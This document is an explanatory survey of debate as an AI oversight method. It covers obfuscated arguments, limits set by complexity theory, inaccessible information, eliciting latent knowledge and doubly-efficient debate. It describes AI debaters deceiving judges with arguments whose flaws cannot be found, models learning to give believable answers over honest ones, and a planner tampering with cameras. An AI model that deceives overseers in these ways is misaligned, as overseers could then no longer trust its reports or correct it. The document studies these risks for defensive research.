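The honest debater says that a test of this kind shows RSA-2048 is composite. The debater supports the test with a proof in two parts, arguing that a certain lemma is true and that the lemma implies every number the test identifies as composite is composite.

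The dishonest debater picks a number *X* and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below *X* and none above *X*. They choose *X* so that both debaters think a factor is equally likely to be on either side. For simplicity, we can consider only numbers up to the square root of RSA-2048. Exactly one of its two prime factors is in that range, so exactly one of the two claims is false. Halving the range until only one number is left takes roughly a thousand rounds. An honest debater who could choose the correct half every time would have factored RSA-2048 by the end of the debate.

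The honest debater can't do this. They can only say that one of the two claims must be wrong because their own proof is right. The dishonest debater can likewise say that the honest proof must contain a mistake, although they don't know where. As both sides keep splitting their arguments, each dispute ends with one debater calling a statement certain and the other giving it a small chance of being false. All of these statements are true in the honest proof and almost all are true in the dishonest argument, where the judge would see a false one only in the very rare debate that happened to reach the factor.

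Barnes and Christiano don't believe this example would defeat debate. A judge can see that the two arguments are different, and could learn that finding a mistake in a proof about a primality test is much easier than factoring a huge number. The opponent's failure to find a mistake in the proof would then be evidence that there isn't one, while failure to find a factor would be very little evidence that none exists. The rules could also ban arguments that depend on a search nobody can carry out. One reader of the post asked why the judge couldn't check every step of the honest proof. Barnes's remarks to Filan suggest that a judge probably could, since the proof is not very long.

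The example shows how an argument can leave the honest debater with no way to refute it, but it is poor evidence that judges would be fooled. Barnes and Christiano expected sound and flawed arguments to be harder to tell apart in practical cases. They mention incorrect mathematical proofs that people believed for years.

### Why the judge can't tell the difference

An obfuscated argument works only if an honest argument could look the same to the judge. Barnes and Christiano list the conditions for both.

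| | Obfuscated argument | Honest argument that resembles it |
|---|---|---|
| What both debaters know | The conclusion is wrong | The conclusion is right |
| Errors in the argument | A few, which are enough to overturn it | None, but a few would be enough |
| Searching for an error at random | Would take far too long | Would take far too long |
| What the opponent says | There is an error, but I can't say where | There is an error, but I can't say where |
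| Any step the judge checks | Almost always correct | Always correct |

The honest debater must also be unable to convince the judge that the opponent would have found an error if the argument contained one. In the factoring example, the honest debater could convince the judge of this, because the judge could learn that errors in the primality proof are easy to find. In other cases the opponent might be unable to find an error, or the honest debater might not know whether the opponent could. The honest debater might also know that errors would be easy to find but be unable to explain why, for instance if the reason is an intuition based on many past examples.

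If all these conditions hold, neither of the judge's two simple policies works. A judge who accepts any argument in which nobody can show an error will accept obfuscated ones, so debate loses soundness. A judge who rejects long arguments whenever the opponent insists there is an error will also reject honest ones, so debate loses completeness.

Scoring the debaters' probabilities gives the honest side an advantage only in theory. In a tree with a million statements, the dishonest debater says the final statement is certain, and the honest debater gives it about a one in a million chance of being false. The honest debater would come out ahead over many millions of debates, but almost all of that advantage comes from the rare debates that reach the false statement, and training may never include one.

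Barnes and Christiano considered two possible signs of an obfuscated argument, one of which is that it doesn't reflect the dishonest debater's real reasons for believing something. But honest debaters often have to argue differently from how they reached their conclusion too. They may have relied on shortcuts and instincts that a layperson wouldn't accept, and in a debate they have to justify these or do without them.

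The honest arguments about physics were long and conjunctive, as obfuscated arguments are. One honest argument had around 30 statements with less than half of it written out. The largest disagreement at the bottom was over a statement that one debater called almost certain and the other gave a probability of 96%. To side with the honest debater in such cases, a judge would often need to be at least 99% confident, which Barnes and Christiano think is probably unreasonable. An honest argument about icebergs had more than 20 statements, and only one branch had reached something the judge could check. The honest debater would probably have lost on another branch, where they hadn't considered which Wikipedia quotations would be available as support. Fixing this would have required going back to discuss all the forces on the iceberg, including its slight buoyancy in air.

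There is less evidence that obfuscated arguments work in practice. Barnes and Christiano say that, as far as they can tell, they could construct such arguments for every physics question they had been studying. They published example trees for the iceberg, train and ball questions, but no win rates. They saw no easy way to find the flaws without checking every statement. In April 2021 Barnes told Filan that the researchers had not "robustly experimentally shown" that the strategy works. They had written several arguments, looked them over, and judged that someone could become good at making them with practice.

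Readers of the post raised the same concern. One noticed that the honest debater's probabilities in the ball example were what someone would give knowing only that the conclusion was false, and asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaw. A co-author replied that nobody had tested this systematically, and that AI models might be better at the strategy than people. Without such a test, it is unclear whether a flaw was hard to find or whether these particular debaters had missed it.

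It is also unclear how much obfuscation helps a dishonest debater when debaters can write whatever they like. Barnes and Christiano found examples in free-form debates, but a dishonest debater can also use simpler tactics in them, such as ambiguity or changing the subject. Obfuscation matters most when good rules prevent those tactics.

### What debaters with limited computing power can settle

By December 2020, Barnes and Christiano thought they had been too optimistic in hoping that AI models with limited computing power could represent a problem cleverly enough to find the right path through an argument too large to write out. They argue that if the honest debater's computing power is limited, we can essentially trust only conclusions that the debater would have enough computing power to verify. For debaters that run in polynomial time, this means questions in the complexity class MA.

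MA stands for Merlin–Arthur. Merlin has unlimited computing power and writes a single proof. Arthur has polynomial time and can toss coins, so he can, for example, check randomly chosen parts of a calculation. A question is in MA if some proof will convince Arthur with high probability whenever the answer is "yes", and no proof is likely to convince him when the answer is "no". Arthur tosses his coins only after Merlin has written the proof, and he can't ask Merlin anything. Without the coins, this would be the definition of NP. Many theorists suspect that MA and NP are the same class.

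An exchange under the post explains how debate can solve problems in MA. A reader suggested that each debater first write out a complete argument in language the judge can understand, then quote short passages from the other's text. The honest debater could then find a contradiction or an unsupported statement in the dishonest argument. One of the authors agreed that this works and said it was close to how they expected to run debate in practice. But a debater with polynomial time can write only a polynomial number of steps, so the method is limited to arguments of that length.

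If developers have the resources to check every step, they also have less need for elaborate rules. Barnes and Christiano suggest that both debaters could write out their entire proofs, and a model trained to imitate a human checker could then look through them for flaws.

Barnes and Christiano offer the MA limit as an analogy and don't prove it. If it is right, the second debater adds almost nothing in terms of complexity classes, which removes most of the advantage that debate appeared to have in 2018. Irving and colleagues had put the limit without an opponent at NP, and MA is at most slightly larger.

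Debate might still be very useful in practice, because a polynomial limit on the debaters can be much looser than the limit on the judge. An argument with a million statements is far too long for a person to check, but an AI may be able to check all of it. Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate may let people verify arguments too large for them to understand unaided, although the arguments may have to be small compared with the computation used in training.

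### Small or robust arguments

Barnes and Christiano suggest a practical test for arguments when debaters can't reliably locate flaws. We should assume that the debaters search at random, and trust an argument only if a random search would find a flaw if the conclusion were wrong. An argument could pass by being small enough that a random search would find even a single flaw, or by being robust, meaning that its conclusion is correct unless many of its steps are wrong.

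The following figures assume that Bob guesses at every split and that the false statements are spread evenly.

| Type of argument | Statements at the bottom | False statements needed to overturn it | Debates before Bob finds one, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 32 | 1 | 32 |
| Large, and fails with one error | 1,048,576 | 1 | 1,048,576 |
| Large, and tolerates about a thousand errors | 1,048,576 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
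| Large, and tolerates errors in almost 10% of its statements | 1,048,576 | 104,858 | 10 |

Catching a dishonest debater in one debate out of ten can be enough to deter dishonesty if the loss from being caught is more than nine times the gain from getting away with it. If the chance of being caught were one in a million, the loss would have to be about a million times the gain, and training would rarely produce an example of dishonesty being caught for the debater to learn from.

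The test reverses part of the earlier prediction. When debaters can't find errors, a long argument that fails with a single mistake goes from being the best case for them to the worst. The new prediction is also harder to apply, because someone has to know in advance how many errors an argument can contain before its conclusion fails. In Li and colleagues' example of the 99 papers, the margin made this easy to see. It is much less obvious for an argument about icebergs, where one misunderstood force could change the answer.

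Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions can't be justified by arguments that are small or robust enough. They thought researchers could either look for a restricted class of arguments in which debaters can reliably find flaws, or find a way to trust what a model has learned from data without a step-by-step argument. They turned to the second approach next.

### Replies at the time

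Several readers asked whether a debate could expose obfuscation directly. One proposed that the honest debater start a new debate about whether the opponent's argument is obfuscated. One of the post's authors agreed that this was the obvious next step. But an expert's reasons for suspicion may be hard to defend. A physicist who has worked through many problems might say that one way of setting up a question feels clean and another feels as if it will get messy. Barnes made a similar point in conversation with Filan. In mechanics she might be suspicious of a complicated argument about forces, because arguments about energy are usually simpler. In quantum physics, which she didn't know, she would have no idea what a reasonable argument looks like, and most judges would be in that position on most questions.

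This reply is reasonable, but it concerns what the judge can be persuaded of, not whether the flaw can be found. If experts can usually recognise an obfuscated argument, a judge might learn how reliable the experts' suspicions are by testing them on questions with known answers. Nobody had tried this with the physics debates.

Another reader doubted that obfuscation explains most bad arguments. The reader argued that people with different worldviews hold sets of false beliefs that support one another, so comparing their arguments step by step won't bring them to agree. This describes many political and religious disputes fairly well, but it is a weaker objection to Barnes and Christiano's claim, which is about debaters who both know the right answer.

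Shah (2021), who worked at the AI company DeepMind, was less worried. In *Complex and subtly incorrect arguments as an obstacle to debate*, published in his newsletter on AI alignment research, he called the problem challenging but was unsure whether it would occur in practice. He thought researchers should be able to address it with whatever techniques they use to make AI systems robust in general, though he said he felt very confused about how the two were related. Barnes and Christiano's post drew a follow-up question about which techniques he meant.

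Shah also noted that the same problem affects iterated amplification, a related method in which a model learns to answer hard questions by splitting them into easier ones for copies of itself. This method has no opponent, but the model may be unable to answer some of the smaller questions. An author of the post explained that such a split can lead to a wrong answer, and that we can't always distinguish it from a good split without working through the entire tree of questions. If so, switching from debate to another method based on subclaims would not avoid the problem.

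Barnes remained pessimistic, and in 2025 she still did not think a new protocol had settled the question. She told Filan that other people should not necessarily find the case so far convincing, but that she expected the problem to make debate significantly less powerful than the researchers had hoped.

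## 2020 to 2022: knowledge that does not break down into steps a judge can check

In the water-pipe debate, the honest debater knew the answer but couldn't find the wrong step in the opponent's argument. Barnes and Christiano attributed this difficulty to how experts come to know things. Their explanation also applies to a harder case, in which the honest debater has no step-by-step argument to offer.

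One hypothesis is that there are broadly two ways to know something. One is to reason step by step, as in logic or a calculation. The other is to learn from many examples and generalise. A programmer can trace a function line by line and show that it returns the wrong value. The same programmer may also feel sure that some code will be hard to maintain, but have little more to say for it than that similar code has been hard to maintain before.

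Debate is designed to check step-by-step reasoning. Barnes and Christiano thought it plausible that much of what a model knows can be supported by a human-judgeable argument, one written out so that a person can check each step. But they noticed that human experts are often right to be 90% confident in an answer even when they couldn't, in a reasonable time, write an argument that would justify the same confidence in a layperson. Experts have concepts that keep their reasoning short, and the argument becomes much longer without them. Experts may also trust those concepts because of long experience, and have no derivation of them from simpler principles.

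### Too long, mismatched or missing

A judge who hears "I'm sure, but I can't prove it to you now" could be facing any of three problems.

The argument may simply be too long to read, as in the prime-counting game. This is the problem debate was meant to solve.

The argument may instead exist in a form that doesn't match how the AI knows the answer. In the water-pipe debate, the honest side reasoned about energy and so had no way to find an error in an argument about pressure. Barnes and Christiano describe two versions of this mismatch. In one, every argument a layperson could follow is so unwieldy that the AI couldn't reliably find an error in it. In the other, the AI would notice an error in a particular argument but couldn't convince the judge that it exists.

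Finally, an AI's only reason for its answer may be a pattern that held throughout its training, which leaves no argument for a judge to check. Barnes told Filan that debate could handle this in theory. A debater can say how well a rule of thumb worked on each half of the training data, and the opponent can dispute either figure. Repeated halving would then narrow the dispute to a single example. But an efficient model doesn't record how each of its rules of thumb performed on each example, so the debaters would have no basis for choosing which half to dispute.

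Barnes's example suggests that whether an argument is mismatched or missing depends partly on what the debaters remember. Barnes also assumes that each training example shows whether the rule of thumb worked, but some training data never show this for the question people care about.

### Translating a language that nobody else can read

*Unsupervised translation as a safety problem* (Christiano, 2020) gives an example of this. Suppose developers have a large collection of English text and another in an alien language, which Christiano calls Klingon. None of the texts are translations of each other, and nobody speaks both languages. The developers train a language model on both collections until it writes fluently in each. The model now seems to have learned a lot about what Klingon sentences mean, and the developers want it to explain them in English as well as it can. A good explanation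 might be that a word refers to a small animal, probably something like a frog, with a note that this is uncertain.

Human ratings can't teach the model to do this, because a rater who doesn't know Klingon can't tell which of two explanations is better. Researchers had already published methods for translating without matched texts. Christiano found them impressive, but he saw no reason to think they drew on everything a model understood, and as far as he knew they couldn't produce explanations that indicate uncertainty.

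Christiano then considers a debate about the word "qapla". One AI claims it means "great success" and the other claims it means "minor success". To settle this by debate, the AIs would have to split the disagreement into simpler questions, and he sees several obstacles to doing that.

1. The debaters can quote phrases that contain "qapla", but each phrase is only weak evidence, so the judge has to combine many of them.
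2. To interpret a phrase, the debaters have to agree on what the rest of it means, which may be just as hard as the original question.
3. The debaters may not be able to find the right phrases. A person who speaks Spanish and English doesn't remember every text that taught them what a word means.

Weak evidence alone would not make the debate fail. If each phrase favoured "great success" by odds of 1.05 to 1 and the phrases were independent, about 95 of them would take an undecided judge to odds of 100 to 1. Kovařík and Carey had found that debate works well with evidence of this kind. But the judge can't read any of the 95 phrases. If a phrase contains four other words, the debaters first have to settle four more meanings, each of which depends on further phrases, and some of those may contain "qapla" again. The argument tree keeps growing without reaching a statement the judge can check.

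No single step can prove the translation from Klingon right, because the evidence for it is how well a whole system of meanings fits the whole collection of texts. The texts show which words tend to occur together, but they never pair a Klingon sentence with its English meaning, so even a debater with a perfect memory of the training data couldn't point to one example that settles the dispute.

Christiano suggests training a second model, a helper, alongside the first. A person reads part of a Klingon text, asks the helper what the words mean, and guesses the next word. Developers can check these guesses, and they reward the helper when the guesses are good. The person later uses the same helper to judge proposed translations. Developers therefore test whether the helper's explanations are useful in general, instead of relying on an argument for each translation. Barnes and Christiano saw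 this approach, which they call imitative generalisation or learning the prior, as a way to handle problems that debate can't.

Christiano calls the proposal a "vague hope". One reader of the post pointed out that if the next word is the Klingon for "pineapple", the helper could tell the person the word, or invent a story about a spiky fruit that goes on pizza, and the person would still guess correctly. Christiano had already noted that the helper could be another copy of the Klingon model unless the scheme starts with sensible assumptions about which helpers are likely, but nobody had a reliable way to write such assumptions down.

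Another reader proposed having the two AIs debate whole dictionaries, which would avoid disputes about single words. Each would write a complete Klingon–English dictionary, and the judge would pick a random passage and decide which dictionary was more helpful for understanding it. Someone replied under the post that repeated debates over full dictionaries would take too many resources, and that a person with a Spanish dictionary is still a mediocre translator. They also suggested that the best measure of "helpful" was whether the dictionary helped a person predict the next word, which would mean relying on the helper again. They conceded that rough assumptions might be enough for translation, where a helper mostly has to explain terms.

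The Klingon case is a thought experiment that nobody tested with debaters. It is a convincing example of knowledge that debate can't easily check, but it doesn't show how often such knowledge matters. Christiano expected this kind of knowledge to matter more over time. A company can hire Spanish speakers to check Spanish, but no human expert will have the knowledge that a model acquires by writing its own programs and learning which ones work. If such a model recommended a business plan based on its intuition, its users would have to trust it or risk falling behind competitors who did.

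### Inaccessible information

Christiano calls facts "inaccessible information" if a model may know them but people cannot reliably get them out of it. Information is accessible if people can check it, or if a model that learns to report things people can check will also report it correctly. Often an outward sign is accessible but the thing it indicates is not.

| People can check this | They can't check this directly |
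|---|---|
| What Alice will say | What Alice is thinking |
| What a bank statement shows | How much money the account holder really has |
| Whether a patient is coughing | What the patient's immune system is doing |
| Whether an argument is convincing | Whether the argument is correct |

The last row describes the judge's position in a debate. The judge's verdict shows which argument was convincing, and developers hope to infer from it which was correct.

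*Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* illustrates the gap with a world that has machine learning but has never discovered Newton's mechanics. Its inhabitants record the planets' positions for a few hundred days and train a model that predicts them accurately many days ahead. They can check a prediction by waiting, but accurate predictions don't give them the laws of motion, even if the model has learned something equivalent. Similarly, two such models could usefully debate where a planet will be next week, but perhaps not why it will be there.

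Scientific theories are usually simple enough for people to study once they are written down. Christiano worried more about intuition, which may consist of many small judgments whose best justification is a good track record.

He also thought that training might encourage models to hide what they know. Suppose a model can predict what Alice will say, and developers start asking it whether she is happy. It could learn to describe its picture of her state of mind, or to give the answer the questioner would find most believable. Describing the picture requires a new way of putting it into words, while giving believable answers only requires the model's existing ability to predict people. If developers can't check the answers, training rewards believable answers at least as much as honest ones.

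An opponent helps with this only if it can show the judge evidence. Suppose one AI, to please the judge, says that Alice is happy. Its opponent can win by quoting a letter in which she complains. If the opponent's only evidence is a faint pattern across thousands of her messages, the judge has no better reason to believe the opponent than the first AI. Christiano concluded in 2020 that debate probably wouldn't be enough by itself to align very capable AI. He thought the same about iterated amplification, and he didn't know of any other method that made progress on the problem.

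*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), from the Alignment Research Center, turned this into a specific research problem. In the paper's scenario, a model predicts what cameras and other sensors will show, and a planning program searches for actions that lead to good-looking predictions. Some of those actions tamper with the cameras, so that the pictures show happy people whatever is happening. The prediction model may represent the tampering internally, because it has to predict the faked pictures. The problem is how to train the model to report the tampering.

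Debate could expose some of these plans. Barnes described to Filan a debate in which one AI proposes a plan and the other says that the first AI really chose it for some consequence that people wouldn't like. If the second AI can support this with evidence the judge can follow, such as a line in the plan that changes the camera's settings, the judge rejects the plan. If it can't, and the plan otherwise looks good, the judge approves the plan even if it would tamper with the camera.

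Barnes suggested to Filan that people may forget their reasons because they have rarely needed to keep them. Debate rewards an AI for explaining its reasoning convincingly, so an AI trained on it might learn to think in ways it can explain, and mismatched arguments would then become rarer. This would help less with Klingon, where the evidence itself is spread across the whole collection of texts.

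### The case against splitting problems up

Other critics doubted that people can generally divide hard problems into small parts, which matters for both debate and iterated amplification. Some questions clearly can be divided. *Question decomposition improves the faithfulness of model generated reasoning* gives the example of whether the cartoon dog Scooby-Doo could fit in a kangaroo's pouch. A model separately answers what kind of animal Scooby-Doo is, how big a Great Dane is and how big a pouch is. The dog stands at least 32 inches tall and the pouch is about 12 inches deep, so anyone can combine the answers. Splitting questions also made the models' written reasoning more faithful to how they actually reached their answers.

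Critics don't deny that such questions exist, but in 2022 one of them argued that companies already show how badly people split up harder problems, despite strong financial reasons to do it well. For example, a business owner who knows what a contract should achieve and a lawyer who knows contract law will usually write a worse contract together than a business owner who is also an expert in the law. The critic also compared debate to a very long jury trial in which the jury sees only the parts of the case that the lawyers choose to show, and doubted that juries are known for accuracy.

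An engineer who agreed gave an example from hardware design. Ten people can design a better product than one, but in his experience they have to keep explaining their work to each other until everyone understands most of it. Sometimes the best way to fix a laser problem is to change an algorithm, and sometimes a chip problem disappears when somebody realises that the customer needs something else. He thought a hundred people who each worked a tenth as long would fail completely, because nobody would know enough to notice these solutions.

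Ought, a research organisation, studied how well people can work this way. Its *Factored Cognition* lists several projects, including software for repeatedly splitting questions and an experiment called relay programming. The puzzles in the relay were similar to those in Project Euler, a collection of mathematical problems that people solve by writing code. Each person worked on a puzzle for only a few minutes and wrote notes in a shared document before the next person took over.

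According to a participant, whose account the critic reported second-hand, people spent most of their turn trying to understand the notes, repeated each other's work and made little cumulative progress. Eventually somebody would ignore the notes and solve the whole puzzle in one turn. One of the people behind the experiment also said that the groups had found the puzzles hard, but concluded that the experiment didn't settle much about splitting problems in general, because the cause could have been the choice of puzzles, the make-up of the teams or the software.

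### Replies to the critics

One defender of decomposition had predicted this result. Before anybody played the relay, he estimated that ten-minute turns would make one of the puzzles more than fifty times slower to solve, and that it would take over 250 hours of work, or 1,500 people, unless somebody who could solve it alone happened to take a turn. He was more optimistic about easier puzzles and longer turns, and he believed Ought had deliberately chosen very hard tests. The failure was weak evidence against his view because he had expected it.

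Defenders also argued that AIs would have advantages over employees. Copies of one AI would share an aim, so they wouldn't compete for credit or promotion. Developers could work out a detailed way of cooperating once and give it to every copy, while a company has to train each person. The critics replied that much of the difficulty is in sharing information, which is hard even for people who want the same thing. One example was a shared house early in the COVID-19 pandemic, where the residents trusted each other but spent hours every week negotiating rules about risk. They saved most of that time by replacing the rules with a charge of one dollar for each unit of infection risk that a resident brought home.

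The two sides also disagreed about how much decomposition has to achieve. Defenders pointed out that large companies and production lines get a great deal done by dividing work. The critics accepted this, but said a method for making AI safe has to work on every part of the problem, so a single part that people can't split might make the method fail. This is a fair objection to relying on decomposition for everything, but it is weaker if developers use debate only for tasks they have reason to think can be split.

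The most important reply for debate is that the judge doesn't have to work out how to break the problem down. In the relay, nobody knew the solution, so people had to divide up a problem they didn't yet understand. In debate, an AI that already understands the answer chooses the subclaims, and the judge only has to check whether the disputed ones hold and whether they support the conclusion. This is usually much easier, just as a student may be able to follow each line of a proof they could never have found.

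The relay is poor evidence about debate because it tested whether people can solve problems in small pieces, while debate needs an AI that can explain a solution in small pieces. The engineer's laser example is a better challenge, because a judge could confirm every statement about the laser and never learn that a different algorithm would make it unnecessary. Debate can handle this too, since the opponent sees the whole design and can point out the alternative. But someone still has to find subclaims that a layperson can check, and in the Klingon case even an AI that understands the language perfectly may have none to offer.

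### How common such knowledge might be

The question came up again when *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) announced a new protocol intended to deal with obfuscated arguments. In the comments on the post, Barnes considered the hope that an honest debater can usually find a sufficiently compact argument that doesn't collapse because of a small error. She thought counterexamples were easy to give, and cited Christiano's translation case, but said they might be relatively rare. She also wondered whether the honest debaters in her own physics experiments had used the wrong tactics and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence.

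Barnes thought it might also be possible to handle mismatched arguments with a protocol that detects when a debate follows the structure of the debaters' own understanding. The debaters would then quickly know which branch contained an error, and judges could trust some long and fragile arguments that they would otherwise have to reject. She didn't expect this to reveal everything a model knows, because a model might still know things that it can't support with an argument people can understand.

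Barnes had required an argument to be compact and to tolerate small errors. Irving added that it must consist of claims that the AI making it can judge correctly. The condition is needed because mathematicians can rewrite almost any problem in an algebraic form that provides plenty of independent evidence, but the AI would have no practical way to work out what that evidence was. The condition excludes such arguments, and whether enough others remain depends on how AI systems come to know things.

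Jacob Pfau, who also took part in the discussion and proposed a dataset of questions about research judgment, thought experience with current models already gave good reason to expect that training on tasks people can check would generalise usefully to tasks that are harder to check. He thought the practical value of debate depends on how many resources it takes to make that generalisation more reliable. In Christiano's example, this would mean training a model on languages people can read and relying on it to translate Klingon just as honestly. Nobody would need an argument for each word, but people who can't read Klingon would have no direct way to tell whether the training had worked.

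## 2023 to 2024: writing the whole argument out

In 2020, a reader of Barnes and Christiano's post suggested that debaters write out their complete arguments and then quote each other's mistakes. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) proved in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that a very similar procedure works when the honest debater has limited computing power, even if the dishonest one has no limit.

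"Doubly efficient" means that the honest debater and the judge can both do their part in a reasonable time. The 2018 theorem required this only of the judge, so an honest debater might have had to search through every possible solution to win. The new guarantee removes that difficulty, but it covers only tasks where an AI can write out the entire argument in steps that a person could check.

### How the protocol works

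The debaters start from instructions in ordinary language. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn. The instructions tell the AI to search for studies, leave out any with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomised trials that measured final exam performance after at least six weeks, and then run a particular statistical analysis. A computer could follow some of these instructions mechanically, but deciding whether a study has a clear flaw requires judgment.

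1. Alice carries out the instructions and writes down every step. Where a step calls for judgment, she writes what she predicts a person would answer.
2. Bob points to one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge reads that step and whatever it directly relies on, and asks a person at most one question. Alice wins if the step is right, and Bob wins if it is wrong.

If Alice left out a study because of a flaw and Bob disputes this, a person only has to look at that one study.

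An honest Alice wins because her record has no wrong step for Bob to point to. If Alice's conclusion is false, an honest Bob can carry out the instructions himself and compare the two records. At the first line where they differ, everything Alice relied on is correct, so her mistake must be in that line. Extra computing power doesn't help her, because Bob can find the mistake by doing the task once.

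Some tasks ask for a solution, such as a plan, but the instructions describe only how to check one. Alice then writes down her solution, followed by the record of the check. The theorem doesn't count the time she needs to find the solution, so it guarantees only that she can defend a good plan once she has found one.

### The bounds

Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare each quantity with *T*, the number of steps needed to do the task without having to convince anyone of the answer. In the table, *S* is the amount of memory the task needs, *l* is the length of one question to a person, and *K* measures how sensitive the result is to small changes in people's answers. The entries show how fast each quantity grows, ignoring constant factors.

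| Version | Honest debater's time | Judge's time | Questions to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed answers, disputes settled by repeated halving | *T* log *T* | *S* log *T* | Constant |
| Fixed answers, full record | *T* log *T* | *l* log *T* | Constant |
| Random answers, full record | *K*² *T* log *T* | *K*² + *l* log *T* | *K*² |

The dishonest debater has unlimited time in every version. An honest debater does little more work than the task requires. The extra factor of log *T* comes from keeping track of positions in the record, and for a million steps, log<sub>2</sub> *T* is about 20.

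In the halving version, the judge has to read Alice's description of the computation at each midpoint, which takes a long time if the computation uses a lot of memory. With a full record, the judge can go straight to the disputed step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues later used the same method to show that the number of bits a judge has to read grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps in the computation.

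These results cover the oracle versions of NP and MA, where a person could check a proposed solution with a polynomial number of judgments. They support Barnes and Christiano's suggestion that debaters with limited computing power can settle roughly the questions in MA. The theorems do not cover the rest of PSPACE. In the holiday example, Alice could show that Alaska beats 9,999 other destinations by writing out 9,999 comparisons, all of which Bob could check. In the 2018 game, she could make the same claim about far more destinations than anyone could list, because Bob would name a better one if there were one.

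### When people give different answers

People often disagree about whether a study has a clear flaw. In the 2024 version of the paper, published at the machine-learning conference ICML, Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat a judgment as the answer of a randomly chosen person. Alice now has to predict what proportion of people would say yes. If she says three quarters of people would find a clear flaw in a study and Bob disputes this, the judge asks many people and checks whether the result is close enough to three quarters.

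Alice must also continue the record with a definite yes or no at each step. If she could choose the answer, she could describe a series of individually plausible events that all favoured her, which is the problem Irving and colleagues left open in 2018. In the new protocol, the debaters determine the answer together, each picking a number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the two numbers and drop any whole part, and the answer is yes if the result is no larger than Alice's stated probability. For example, if she says 0.75 and the numbers are 0.6 and 0.9, the sum is 1.5, which becomes 0.5, so the answer is yes. The result is random as long as one honest debater picks at random, whatever the other does.

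Small errors in Alice's probabilities can still add up. An error of one part in *T* at each of *T* steps may change the conclusion completely. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require the task to be *K*-Lipschitz, which means that if the probability of a yes to each question changes by at most some small amount, the probability of the final answer changes by less than *K* times that amount.

They compare the average answer in a population, which small errors hardly affect, with whether an odd number of people say yes, which is extremely sensitive to them. Suppose 1,000 people are all certain to say no. If each instead has an independent 0.1% chance of saying yes, the expected share of yes answers rises by only 0.1 percentage points, but the chance of an odd number of yes answers rises from zero to about 43%.

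Conjunctive arguments can have the same problem. If each of 1,000 steps needs approval from one randomly chosen person, and the approval rate for every step falls from 100% to 99.9%, the chance that all the steps pass falls to about 37%. If the instructions instead required a majority vote of three people on each step, the chance would rise back to 99.7%. This works only if most people agree about each step, so it would not help with a long chain of steps on which people are almost evenly split.

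*K* can be as large as *T*, but the protocol saves human effort only if *K* is much smaller than the square root of *T*. The constants are also very large. Under the paper's formula for *K* = 1, the judge collects about 20 million answers on the disputed question and rejects Alice's probability if it is off by more than about 0.2 percentage points. For any task with fewer than 20 million steps, asking a person about every step would take fewer answers. The theorem describes how the number of judgments grows, and a practical version could presumably accept much rougher estimates. Still, the "constant number of judgments" is one when people's answers are fixed and could be millions when they are random.

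In this version, the judge has at least a 60% chance of reaching the right verdict. Repeating the debate 101 times and taking the majority verdict would raise this to about 98%. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also verified the theorem in Lean 4, a program that checks proofs mechanically, mainly to learn Lean.

### Why obfuscation doesn't work here

An obfuscated argument depends on statements that nobody has expanded yet. In the tree with 1,048,576 statements at the bottom, Bob had to choose a branch before he could see what was in it. Under the new rules, Alice writes down all of those statements first. Bob reads them and points to the false one, and the judge still checks only one statement.

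The factoring example fails for a related reason. Alice wanted to claim that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below some number *X*. A person can't judge that claim in one step, so she would have to write out a check of every possible factor, which would take too long on any computer. If she left the claim as a single line, Bob could point to it and nobody would accept it.

Bob must be able to tell which steps a person would reject. Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume he can, but say that this may attribute too much power to AI systems. They leave open whether the guarantee would hold if debaters could predict human judgments only approximately. Writing everything out makes the search for an error short enough to finish, but the debater still has to recognise the error. In the water-pipe debate, for example, an honest debater who had every line of the Bernoulli argument might still misread the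 line with the mistake.

### Why human judgment is an oracle

In June 2024 Brown-Cohen and colleagues explained their model and its limits in the post *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*. They wanted to know the largest class of problems for which a small amount of human judgment can provide the same training incentives as an unlimited amount. To answer this, they had to count human judgments separately from the rest of the computation, and an oracle makes that easy.

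A debater consults the oracle by predicting what a person would say, using what the AI learned in training, while the judge consults it by asking an actual person. Only the judge's questions count as human effort, so the tasks can become much longer without requiring more work from people. The debaters don't have to report their predictions honestly.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues had another reason for this choice, which they give in the paper. Complexity theorists already had powerful ways to check a single AI. A judge who puts random questions to one all-powerful AI can settle any problem in PSPACE, and there are ways to encode a solution so that reading three random bits of it is a meaningful check. But these methods need an exact mathematical description of the computation, and nobody has one for human judgment. The general theorems behind them are false once the computation can consult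 a black box. Competition between two debaters still works, because the judge only has to ask the black box about the disputed step. (Theorists later found some checks with one AI that also allow for a black box, as *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) describes.)

The oracle can also stand for search results, sensor readings or the output of other software. Its answers can be random, to represent disagreement between people, but the paper leaves open what happens if the oracle answers some questions wrongly.

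### Arguments that are too long to write

Some AI reasoning may not break down into steps that people can judge. Brown-Cohen and colleagues answer this objection with the extended Church–Turing thesis, the widely held assumption that a standard computer can imitate any other computation with at most a polynomial slowdown. Human judgment and AI reasoning are both computations, so a version of the AI's reasoning in steps that people can judge should exist and be only polynomially longer.

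They concede that this may not be useful in practice. If an argument takes *n* steps in the AI's terms and *n*<sup>100</sup> in human terms, even a ten-step argument becomes 10<sup>100</sup> steps long, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The protocol would still take time close to *T*, as the theorem guarantees, but *T* would now be the length of the human version.

They suggest this could happen when a model learns a shortcut from its training data. An argument that humans can judge might have to go through something like the whole dataset, while the model uses a rule of thumb that takes a tiny fraction of the time. The Klingon translator is an example, because the case for its answer involves the entire collection of texts.

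Much smaller exponents can also cause trouble. Suppose an AI drafts a law with 1,000 clauses, and the danger is that two clauses together give somebody more power than either does alone. A full argument that this never happens would have to cover 499,500 pairs, which an AI could probably write out. If the danger can come from three clauses together, the argument would have to cover about 166 million combinations, even though an expert might notice the dangerous one at a glance.

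### Expanding only the disputed step

The natural response is to let Alice argue in the AI's own terms and expand only the step that Bob disputes. Suppose her argument has 1,000 steps, and each would take another 1,000 to justify to a person, so the full human version would have a million. If Alice writes her 1,000 steps and expands only the one Bob disputes, she writes 2,000. With four such levels, she would write 4,000 steps instead of a trillion.

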